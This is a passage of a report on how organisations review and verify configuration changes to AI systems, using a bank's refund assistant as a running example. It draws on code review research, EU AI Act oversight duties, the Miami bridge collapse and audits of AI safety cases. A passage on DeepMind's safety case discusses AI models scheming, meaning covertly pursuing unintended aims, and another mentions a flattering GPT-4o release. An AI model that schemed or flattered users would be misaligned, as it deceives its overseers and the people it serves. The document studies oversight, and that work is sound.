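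Some of the FCA's comparisons between firms support review. Firms that drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand a change's effects had fewer incidents, and so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year. But with only 23 firms, a few unusual ones can create or hide a pattern. Well-run firms may also have both stable governance and fewer incidents without one causing the other. Most of the board directors who answered the FCA's questionnaire were confident in their ability to assess risks and approve major changes, but their confidence is weak evidence of that ability.

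DORA's 2019 research, based on surveys of people who work in software, found no evidence that a more formal, external review process was associated with a lower change failure rate, but it did find that such processes slowed delivery. DORA argues that teams facing slow approval save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches, and it reports that its data supported this. The FCA's review similarly found that firms that released smaller, more frequent changes had fewer problems.

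The surveys have serious limits as evidence about cause. Respondents described their own organisation's approval process and estimated its failure rate, and people far from the incidents may not know either very well. Rough answers make a modest benefit hard to detect. Failures may also lead organisations to add approval boards, in which case the two would appear together even if the boards caused none of the failures. DORA lists adding process in response to problems as a common mistake. DORA also compared outside approval with lighter review, so its result does not support dropping review altogether.

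DORA thinks outside boards often miss errors because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. It would have boards do other work, such as keeping teams informed of each other's changes and deciding when an earlier release is worth a higher risk. A board can make the release decision without understanding every line, as long as someone who understands the change has explained the risk.

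## What a reviewer must understand and how to test it

Before a board can rely on someone who understands a change, it has to know what that person should understand. The bank's refund limit, which went from $50 to $500 on Wednesday, seemed at first to need only the fraud team. But the assistant still decides which claims to pay, so a customer who could talk it into an undeserved $50 can now talk it into $500. A good review of this edit draws on four kinds of knowledge:

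| Kind of knowledge | What the reviewer needs to find out | Who at the bank probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| The component | Where the program checks the limit, and what else depends on it | The engineer |
| The setting | How honest and dishonest customers will respond | The fraud team |
| AI behaviour and evaluation | How often the assistant pays a false claim, and how to measure this | A specialist in testing language models |
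| The decision | What the bank gains, what it can afford to lose and what else it could do | The product manager |

In a start-up, one founder might know enough about all four subjects. In a larger company this is unlikely. Suppose one in five of the bank's 200 head-office staff knows enough about each subject, and that knowing one doesn't change the odds of knowing another. The expected number who know all four is 200 × 0.2⁴, or 0.32, so the bank probably has nobody who does. Even if it found someone, that person would have to update their knowledge of AI behaviour with every new model.

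Dividing the knowledge among several people is also risky, as the FAA's handling of MCAS showed. At the bank, the fraud analyst might say that the fraud model will catch most false claims, and the engineer might mention that his team built that model on claims of up to $50. Someone would have to hear both remarks to see a problem. So at least one person has to know enough about each subject to call in the right specialists and notice when their answers don't fit together. She can know much less than the specialists do, but the bank still has to check that she knows enough.

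### The personal understanding statement

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for testing whether people understand a system. They start from the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. They worry that this no longer holds, because teams work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent even if no one understands them.

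Their remedy is a document that Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, had proposed earlier, drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's work on what it is to understand something. In this personal understanding statement, the person making a decision claims to understand it well enough and gives evidence for the claim. The statement covers four objects:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe
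- the system in its context, including the people and machines around it
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of that decision over the alternatives

The last of these can invalidate the rest. The product manager could understand everything about a $500 limit and still not have asked whether a $150 limit would clear most of the queue.

For each object, the decision-maker shows five abilities. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for them, including these:

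| Ability | What it means | One of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Tracing how the main claims follow from the evidence | Reconstruct the ways the system could cause harm, with the safety case closed |
| Explain | Putting the argument in one's own words | Explain the system without notes, then answer questions for 15 minutes |
| Predict | Saying what would follow if something changed | Predict the effects of changes that an expert has kept back until the test |
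| Challenge | Finding weak points | Find two or three errors that an expert has planted, without knowing how many there are |
| Revise | Saying how the argument would have to change | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

Nobody can reconstruct every part of a large safety case, so the statement labels each part in one of two ways. *Direct grasp* means the decision-maker can explain and defend the part herself. *Warranted deference* means she can't, but she knows the part's role and can say why she is justified in trusting the people who produced it.

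The reviewer keeps a list of what she does not understand. For each entry, she records how much she understands and, separately, whether her decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, she can leave the gap alone. Otherwise, she has to learn more, find someone she can justifiably rely on, or decline to decide.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots for shared workspaces and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the roles of experts and decision-makers. They could not justify deploying the agent as first proposed, so they ended with a more modest decision about whether to invest in further controls and evidence. Writing the statements also exposed gaps in understanding among people who had helped build the safety case. In one register, a team member recorded having no understanding of where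 the case's target of 1 in 10,000 came from, although the decision depended on it. Another wrote that the argument's completeness was a reason to be wary, because a well-built argument can make readers feel they understand it before they do.

However, Barrett and colleagues state that they have not yet tried out the tests to see whether they are practical or effective at showing how much a decision-maker understands. Each team member also took only one of the four objects, so nobody produced a statement covering all of them. Some of the tests have weak marking because the group judges answers by consensus or the decision-maker judges her own.

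The pass marks need checking too. One prediction test has six hidden changes, and a candidate passes with five answers that are correct or well reasoned. If the only possible answers were "riskier" and "safer", someone flipping a coin would get at least five right 11% of the time. Asking for reasons makes a lucky pass less likely, but it may let through a fluent candidate whose predictions are wrong.

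### A short version for the refund limit

The bank could not spend 12 weeks on a refund limit, but the product manager could write a one-page statement in an afternoon. She might begin with the money. Suppose the higher limit saves $8,000 a week in staff time and lost customers. At the old limit, ten dishonest claims a week cost the bank $500. If *n* dishonest claims succeed at the new limit, each for the full $500, the change is worth making as long as:

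500*n* − 500 < 8,000

This holds when *n* is below 17. With ten dishonest claims a week the bank comes out ahead, and with fifty it loses heavily. So the manager doesn't need an exact forecast of fraud, only good grounds for believing that the number will stay under 17. Her register might look like this:

| What she doesn't fully understand | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
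| How the language model works internally | No, only how often it pays false claims | Records the gap and moves on |
| How often it pays false claims | Yes | Asks for a test with 100 invented claims |
| How many dishonest claims a $500 limit will attract | Yes, if the number could reach 17 | Relies on the fraud analyst and writes down why |
| Whether the fraud model works above $50 | Yes | Does not approve until somebody has checked |

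In the third row, "I trust the fraud team" would not be enough. A better reason is that the analyst has records from the last time the bank raised a refund limit, his forecast then was close, and nobody judges his work by the length of the claims queue.

A colleague could then test her by asking what happens if one customer can make three claims a day, or if Friday's new model pays twice as many false claims as the old one. He could also plant an error in the loss estimate by assuming that the number of dishonest claims stays at ten however high the limit goes. Many people would accept that assumption because the arithmetic that follows is correct. If she misses the error, she shouldn't sign a statement that she checked the estimate, but she might still be able to accept the risk on the word of an analyst who did.

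Relying on someone else works only if somebody at the end of the chain has the knowledge. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how the executive could prove that her reliance is justified. In one of their tests, the decision-maker imagines learning that the technical team did not adequately understand a risk she had accepted on its word. Something similar happened at the Hyatt, where each side assumed that the other had designed the connection. The manager can guard against this by asking each person whether they worked out the answer themselves, and following the chain until she reaches the person who did.

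### Do experienced reviewers let fewer faults through?

All this effort assumes that people who know more are better at reviewing. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, and it is mixed.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes studies in which defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less reviewing experience or knew the project less well. In a prominent study, McIntosh and colleagues gathered reviews from five open-source projects but dropped Android and LibreOffice because many of their reviews had no link to a bug report. That left two releases of Qt, a large project written mainly in C++, and one release each of two smaller projects, VTK and ITK. For each component, they compared the defects users reported after release with measures of its code review. One measure counted changes that no major author of the component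 had written or approved, meaning someone responsible for at least 5% of its changes.

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and then on Google Chrome. The apparent influence of the review measures varied from release to release and depended heavily on which variables the researchers kept. Models without the review measures fitted the data as well or better. A component's earlier defects, size and authorship predicted defects more reliably. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the result with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation than these traditional ones.

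Experience can help reviewers even when the results don't show it, because teams tend to give their hardest work to their best people. Suppose a novice reviews 1,000 easy changes, of which 50 are faulty, and catches 40% of the faults. An expert reviews 1,000 difficult changes, of which 100 are faulty, and catches 70%. In both cases 30 faulty changes go live, so the two reviewers look equally good, although the expert is much better. The replication found a broadly similar pattern. Changes without any review discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more defects, so a lack of discussion could look harmful even if it caused none of them.

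Planted errors avoid this problem because every reviewer gets the same faults. A bank that wants to know whether its senior reviewers are better could give ten people the same five edits, two of which are faulty, and compare the results. The faults should resemble ones that have caused trouble before, because reviewers might easily spot an artificial error but miss a real one.

This applies to some parts of an AI configuration more than others. Tool permissions and refund limits work like ordinary software, so a reviewer who knows the component should have the same advantage there, however large that advantage is. Knowing a prompt's history helps too. A reviewer who remembers that the bank added a clumsy sentence after a customer lost money will object when someone deletes it to tidy up.

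It is much less certain that years of approving prompts teach anyone to predict what a new line will do. When a code reviewer misses a bug, the fix usually identifies the faulty line, and the reviewer can learn from it. A prompt reviewer may hear only that customers seem less happy. Unless someone runs an ablation, she never finds out which line was responsible, so she may become more confident without becoming more accurate. What she learned from last year's model may also be wrong for this year's. Requiring a senior engineer's approval for certain changes, as Amazon reportedly does, may therefore be less effective for prompts than for code.

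The bank could give its reviewers better feedback by using another test from Barrett and colleagues, in which the decision-maker writes down a prediction and a confidence level before each test result arrives. For Monday's line, a reviewer might write that the assistant will get three more questions wrong out of 300, and that she is 70% sure the change will be under five. After 50 edits, the bank would know which reviewers predict well. If none do, it should rely on the measurements and disregard seniority.

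### What the law requires

Some laws require the people who oversee AI systems to be competent. Article 14 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

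Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that this summer's amendments did not change that sentence. Like the other high-risk duties, neither this duty nor the previous one applies yet.

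Neither article clearly covers someone who approves configuration changes. An overseer watches a running system and steps in when it goes wrong, whereas an approver decides beforehand how it will work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who oversee AI agents should do part of the job in advance, and that this is compatible with Article 14. On that view, choosing an agent's refund limit would presumably count as oversight, and whoever chose it would need the competence that Article 26 requires. The paper also asks who should be responsible for this advance oversight, since the Act divides the relevant duties between providers and deployers. The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk, in which case the question does not arise.

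A weaker duty applies to AI systems of every kind. Article 4 of the Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission proposed removing this duty, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the legislators kept it in a weaker form. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes the new duty as closer to an obligation of means, which requires effort, than an obligation of result, which requires success.

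According to the *AI literacy* page of Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, organisations need no certificate or standard course to prove compliance. The regulator warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm. It recommends keeping records of the type, content and length of training, and of who took part. With such records, the bank could prove that its product manager attended a two-hour course on language models in March, but not that she would recognise a bad loss estimate.

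For high-risk systems, Article 26 does not define the necessary competence or explain how to demonstrate it, and it lets deployers organise oversight with their own staff. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about what the requirement means. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams asked for evidence tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who has the job but not whether they can do it.

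A European standard on human oversight may eventually fill in some details. The draft, listed in the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN says the draft is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A company that only uses a finished system may therefore find little in it about testing its own staff.

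*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist might have someone tick a box to confirm that the overseer understands the system's limits. In an experiment, the organisation might give the overseer 40 of the system's outputs, ten of them wrong, and count how many errors she catches. The experiment provides much better evidence, but the paper points out that it takes considerable expertise in studying how people use systems. Few companies will run one if an inspector accepts the checklist.

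### Can human oversight work at all?

Some scholars think rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites two critics, Ben Green and Madeleine Clare Elish. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies give officials a reason to adopt flawed algorithms because a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

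The bank's product manager could easily end up in that position. Her name is on all three edits, so the bank can say that a human approved them, and she will be the obvious person to blame for the refunds.

One reply to the critics is that the law requires more than they suggest. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with the EU data protection regulation's Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and so seems to require only that a human take part. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, which takes more than a human's presence. This is a fair reading of the text, but the paper concedes that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be without an objective standard for what is safe enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that inspectors can observe only procedure, such as whether the organisation assigned and trained someone,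 and calls this a poor proxy for effectiveness. Until somebody measures whether overseers catch mistakes, companies with good and bad oversight will have similar paperwork.

Approvers of configuration changes also have some advantages over the people Green has in mind. An official who sees an algorithm's recommendation on a single case may have minutes to decide whether to follow it, and little to compare it with. The product manager can wait a day, ask for a test and consult the fraud team. Green's criticism therefore applies less to change approval if approvers use that time, but it applies fully to a manager who approves every edit within a minute.

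Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that the planned human oversight works. A company could apply the same principle to its reviewers by testing them with planted errors before counting their approval as a safeguard. If reviewers find only one in five of the planted errors, the company should assume that they will miss most faults and should add other protections.

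### Executives and divided sign-off

Competence tests might exclude the people who ought to be accountable. A chief executive would probably fail a test on how her bank's refund program works, but she can stop a release, pay for more staff and answer to the regulator, which a specialist who passes cannot do. If only people who pass may approve changes, engineers will accept losses on behalf of a bank they don't run, and executives will be able to say that the decision wasn't theirs.

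This objection is right about a single test for everybody. The bank can avoid the problem by dividing the sign-off, so that each person signs only for what they know and is tested only on that. For the refund limit, the engineer would sign that the program rejects a $501 claim. The fraud analyst would sign the forecast, and the evaluation specialist would sign the result of the test with false claims. The executive, or a manager with her authority, would sign that the bank accepts the remaining risk. Her test would cover that decision, so she should be able to say roughly how much the bank could lose in a bad week, whose judgement she is relying on and why, and what would make her reverse the change.

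Under Barrett and colleagues' method, a reviewer can defer on one evaluation and still have a defensible level of understanding, as long as she can predict what would follow if that evaluation were wrong. An executive who can't predict this has no basis for accepting the risk, however senior she is.

Divided sign-off can fail as the Hyatt connection did, if each signer assumes that another has checked how the parts fit together. Someone must therefore sign off on that, and the product manager is the natural choice. She would be the one to notice that the forecast relies on a fraud model that nobody has checked above $50.

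Specialists may also not respond when asked to review a change. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) found that in 16% to 66% of proposed software changes, depending on the project, at least one invited reviewer never responded. People who had written more code, or who had taken part in more of their earlier reviews, were more likely to respond. Software teams can often manage with the reviewers who do reply, but the bank can't replace its fraud analyst with a second engineer.

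An executive can overrule the specialists, as happened when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite the doubts of some expert testers. This is sometimes the right decision, because a specialist who sees only the risks may object to every change. The record should include the specialist's objection and the executive's reason for going ahead, so that later readers can tell whether an expert was overruled or no expert reviewed the change.

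An employee who objects to a release needs to know whether her objection can stop it, but AI companies' own rules are often vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that it is not clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%. These grades describe documents from 2025 or earlier, and a company may have a clear procedure that it hasn't published.

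The bank can settle this with one line in its release software that treats a missing signature as a refusal. If the fraud analyst hasn't signed by Wednesday evening, the limit stays at $50 until he signs or a named executive overrules him.

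## Independent verification and its limits

The fraud analyst may hesitate to reject the higher refund limit if the manager who wants it also sets his bonus. He knows more about refund fraud than anyone else at the bank, but customers benefit only if he says what he knows. An outside auditor has no bonus at stake and can object freely, but he may know very little about refunds.

Expertise and independence are separate properties, and a reviewer can have either without the other:

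| | Depends on the people who want the change | Does not depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the change | The fraud analyst sees the problem but may keep quiet | A fraud specialist who reports to the bank's risk committee sees the problem and can say so |
| Does not understand it | A new hire on the author's team misses the problem and would not want to raise it anyway | An auditor who has never tested a language model would gladly object but does not know to what |

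Independence is easier to check than expertise, because an organisational chart shows who reports to whom. A company in a hurry may therefore confirm that a reviewer is independent but only assume that they have the expertise. The bank's rule that authors can't approve their own edits ensures only that two people take part, so the reviewer may still work for the author.

### Three kinds of independence

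Many public bodies follow IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, when they hire outside verifiers. JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook, cites it for the rule that verifiers need technical, managerial and financial independence, both in fact and in appearance.

Verifiers have technical independence if they took no part in the work and form their own view of the problem, preferably with their own tools. They have managerial independence if they decide what to examine and how, and report to someone other than the project's manager. They have financial independence if someone outside the project controls their budget, so that the project's managers can't end an unwelcome inquiry by withholding funds.

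Suppose the bank asks an engineer from another team to check Friday's new model. She has technical independence, but she loses managerial independence if the product manager tells her to check only the answers about fees, and financial independence if her hours are charged to the product manager's budget. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, call independence the most misunderstood feature of this kind of verification. They also warn that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut verification when large changes require more of it.

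American bank supervisors use a different term, *effective challenge*. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in force since April 2026, defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. The experts need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. The bank's fraud analyst has the expertise. He has some standing because the release software treats his missing signature as a refusal. He lacks independence as long as the product manager sets his bonus.

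The guidance gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation, although it does mention conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. That ranking seems right to me, but rigour is harder to see from outside, and a bank that wants to save money can always claim its reviews are rigorous. The guidance does not cover the bank's assistant, but the bank could still use the definition.

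### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below, killing one worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. An outside firm had checked and certified the design. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined that check in detail in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

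The bridge was a concrete truss, in which slanting members connect a deck to a canopy above it. At the north end, a slanting member pushed outward along the deck, and steel bars across the joint had to stop it from sliding. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, miscalculated both the load on this joint and its strength, and specified far too little steel.

Florida's transport department required an independent review because the bridge was of an unusual type. Its manual required a separate firm to verify the design with different software and its own methods, not just check the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to give the job to another of its own offices and had set aside no money for an outside firm. In June 2016 the department told FIGG that this was unacceptable, and FIGG asked for bids.

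Louis Berger, an engineering firm, bid $110,000. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger wrote to FIGG that its price covered a very thorough review and that a lower fee might mean less effort. The next day it accepted $61,000 for the same scope and cut its time from ten weeks to seven. The construction company, MCM, agreed to pay.

Louis Berger's engineer did use different software, but he modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and left out the joints and the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that he and the designer had not agreed on the time and money for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the contract to reflect the narrower review. In February 2017 the engineer signed and sealed a letter certifying that the plans for the bridge's main structure had been "verified by independent review",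 which any reader would have assumed included the joints.

Louis Berger was not qualified for the work either. To review complex concrete bridges in Florida, a firm needed at least three engineers with five years' experience designing them. The state had turned down Louis Berger's application in 2013 because it lacked that experience, but a technical error caused the state's website to list the firm as qualified. FIGG relied on the listing and did not ask for the official letter. The transport department had a record of the refusal but did not look it up when the certificates arrived.

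The review had considerable technical independence, because the reviewer came from another company, had played no part in the design and built his own model. It had little of the other two kinds of independence, because the designer hired him and negotiated his fee and deadline. A reviewer chosen and paid by the university might have insisted on checking the joints, but he might also have been just as unqualified, since the university would have seen the same website.

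The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the state's manual had required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint. That requirement would have left less to negotiate. The equivalent for the bank is a written list of what any verifier must test, such as refunds, false beliefs and the full combination of edits due to go live, with a space for each result. A verifier who runs out of time has to leave a space blank, which the approver can see.

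### The change that nobody reviewed

The last chance to catch the error came thirteen months after the certificate. Cracks at the north joint had grown quickly to more than 40 times the width engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG decided to tighten the steel rods inside the slanting member, probably to press the cracked joint together, and the bridge fell while workers were doing this.

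The member leaned at about 32 degrees to the deck. A pull of *T* along it divides into two parts:

downward = *T* × sin 32° = 0.53*T*

sideways = *T* × cos 32° = 0.85*T*

The rods therefore pushed the joint sideways, in the direction it was already sliding, with 1.6 times the force that held it down. An engineer who had not worked on the design could have done this calculation in a few minutes.

A design change required its own independent review. FIGG's engineer of record, who was legally responsible for the design, said afterwards that he was returning the bridge to an earlier condition, which he did not consider a design change. The rods had been tight while a transporter carried the span to the site, but the bridge now rested on different supports, and its joint had cracked and shifted. The NTSB found that the work was a design change and that someone independent should have reviewed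 it first. According to the firm that administered the construction, someone at a meeting that morning had asked for such a review.

Rolling back one setting does not restore a certified configuration if other parts of the system have since changed. If a bank switches models on Friday and then restores the previous Monday's prompt, it is using a prompt that worked with the old model on a new one. An emergency may justify the rollback, but the certificate for Monday's configuration does not apply to the result.

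### Shared blind spots

The bank could hire a second verifier in case the first misses something. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things.

Suppose each verifier misses 30% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second catches 70% of what the first misses, and the two together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Now suppose that 20 faults in every 100 are of a kind that neither can see. Each verifier misses those 20 and 10 of the other 80, which is 12.5%. Among the 80, both miss 80 × 0.125 × 0.125, or about one fault. Together they miss about 21 in 100. A third verifier of the same kind makes almost no difference:

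| Number of verifiers | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed if all share the 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |

The bank might do better with a less skilled second verifier. Someone who misses half of all faults, but whose errors are independent of the first verifier's, would bring the joint miss rate down to 15%. So a fraud investigator who reads transcripts slowly and overlooks a lot may be more useful than a second language-model specialist who trained in the same place as the first.

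The best-known evidence that people who work separately make the same mistakes comes from the 1980s. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the versions vote, so that two correct programs would outvote a faulty one. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions written this way fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

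Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times in a million. This happened 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. They had made the same error in reasoning about the geometry, without copying from each other or misreading the specification. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group contained several faults that also appeared in other versions, and versions from the two universities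 shared failures.

Knight and Leveson were cautious in their conclusions. They had tested one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they wrote that voting might still work, but less well than the theory predicted. Supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable systems. The technique has come back because language models can now write extra versions cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

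Reviewing a change is a different task from writing a program, so the factor of ten does not apply, but its likely cause does. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes there whoever they are. The hard part of reviewing Monday's line, "Keep answers short", is thinking of the customer who believes something false, and an engineer at the bank and a consultant from another city may both fail to do that.

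They are even more likely to fail together if they use the same evaluation suite. If both run the bank's 300 questions, they are repeating the same test. The Federal Reserve similarly asks banks to consider the combined risk when several of their models rely on common assumptions, data or methods. The bank could ask the second verifier to write her own questions before she sees the first set. To measure how much the two verifiers' errors overlap, it could plant 100 faults in old edits and give both the same set. If each misses 30, and about 9 of those are the same, their errors look independent. If 21 are the same, the second review mostly repeats the first.

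### Reviewing an AI company from outside

Some AI developers now publish their safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, another party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses the result. The paper lists the shortage of people able to review safety cases as an unsolved problem, and it mentions critics who think the cases give false assurance because they are so hard to review well.

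*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a very capable human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests indicated this model lacked them. The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

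Using only the published documents, the reviewers could check whether the conclusion followed from the premises and whether the cited sources supported them. They found weaknesses in both. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition. The literature cited on situational awareness showed at most that this ability matters for safety and comes in degrees. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

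DeepMind had also claimed that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because people working under normal oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers answered with two counterexamples, one a configuration change and the other a software change. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty content-configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. The people involved did not need stealth, because they had permission to change a live system and the ordinary checks failed.

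The reviewers' unanswered questions are more relevant to configuration. The documents did not make clear whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They did not describe which teams would use it, for what, or who would oversee it, and "internal deployment" could have meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers had no hazard analysis, no justification for how long the safety case would stay valid, and no way to tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. Outsiders could not tell whether the safety case would still cover the model if someone at Google gave it a new tool.

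Some of the criticism deserves less weight. Bloomfield helped to develop the method that the team applied, and part of the team's complaint is that DeepMind's case departs from that method's rules, which DeepMind may never have meant to follow. The team also set out to show that the system was not safe, and held what may have been a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. But the missing description of the system would matter under any method. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing information and spent their months on that information instead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models with more involvement from the company.

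### When the system changes after the audit

The external review took three months. A bank that makes three edits a week would make 39 in that time, so the verifier's report would describe a configuration the bank no longer used. With yearly audits, the bank would make about 156 edits between audits.

An auditor could deal with this by stating how far the system may change before the findings lapse. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year's expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for extra training that uses over 10% of the computation used in the model's initial training. Once the developer uses up these allowances, it has to write a new case. This approach suits the dangerous capabilities the safety case addresses, but it would not catch a line like Anthropic's length limits.

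For ordinary faults, the auditor could examine how the bank approves its changes as well as the configuration itself. He might pick 20 of the past year's edits at random, ask for the test results behind each, and rerun some of the tests. If the bank can produce results for only 11, many of the other 136 edits probably lack them too. The check takes days, and its findings don't go out of date when somebody next edits a prompt. But it can't show that this week's configuration is safe, and the auditor should state this plainly in his letter.

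On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The auditor's usefulness will depend on the same details that went wrong in Florida, mainly who sets the audit's scope and fee and whether anyone checks the auditor's qualifications. A company that can choose, pay and replace its auditor has considerable influence over how thorough the audit is.

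Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator who sits with the engineers could learn how the tools, memory and oversight fit together, which the six reviewers of DeepMind's case could not learn. She could also see changes as they happen if the company lets her read the change log, since a new system prompt or tool permission might never appear in the announcement of a new model.

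The same closeness could weaken her independence. After a year in the office she will have made friends on the team and picked up its assumptions, and she may depend on its managers for every document she reads. To protect her independence without requiring her to know less, a second party could pay her, rotate her to another company after a fixed time and publish her findings without the developer's approval.

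### Insiders and outsiders

People inside an organisation know things that an outsider would need months to learn. The engineer at the bank remembers the fraud model's $50 ceiling, which an outside auditor would discover only by thinking to ask or finding the right document. Outsiders also ask engineers to explain things that are fine, which leaves less time for testing.

However, insiders can miss faults because they are used to the system. NASA reports that its verification programme found problems in the software of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. New people with new tools noticed what the others had missed. An insider may also notice a fault but choose not to mention it because the launch is soon or the author is a friend.

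Suppose the fraud analyst spots 70% of faulty edits but raises only 60% of those he spots, because raising the others would embarrass his manager. He stops 42% of faulty edits. An outsider who spots 45% and raises 95% of those stops about 43%. If their misses are independent, together they stop about 67%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the bank might gain more from having the risk committee set the analyst's bonus than from doubling the outsider's fee. If that change led him to raise 90% of the faulty edits he spots, he would stop 63% of them all, at almost no cost to the bank.

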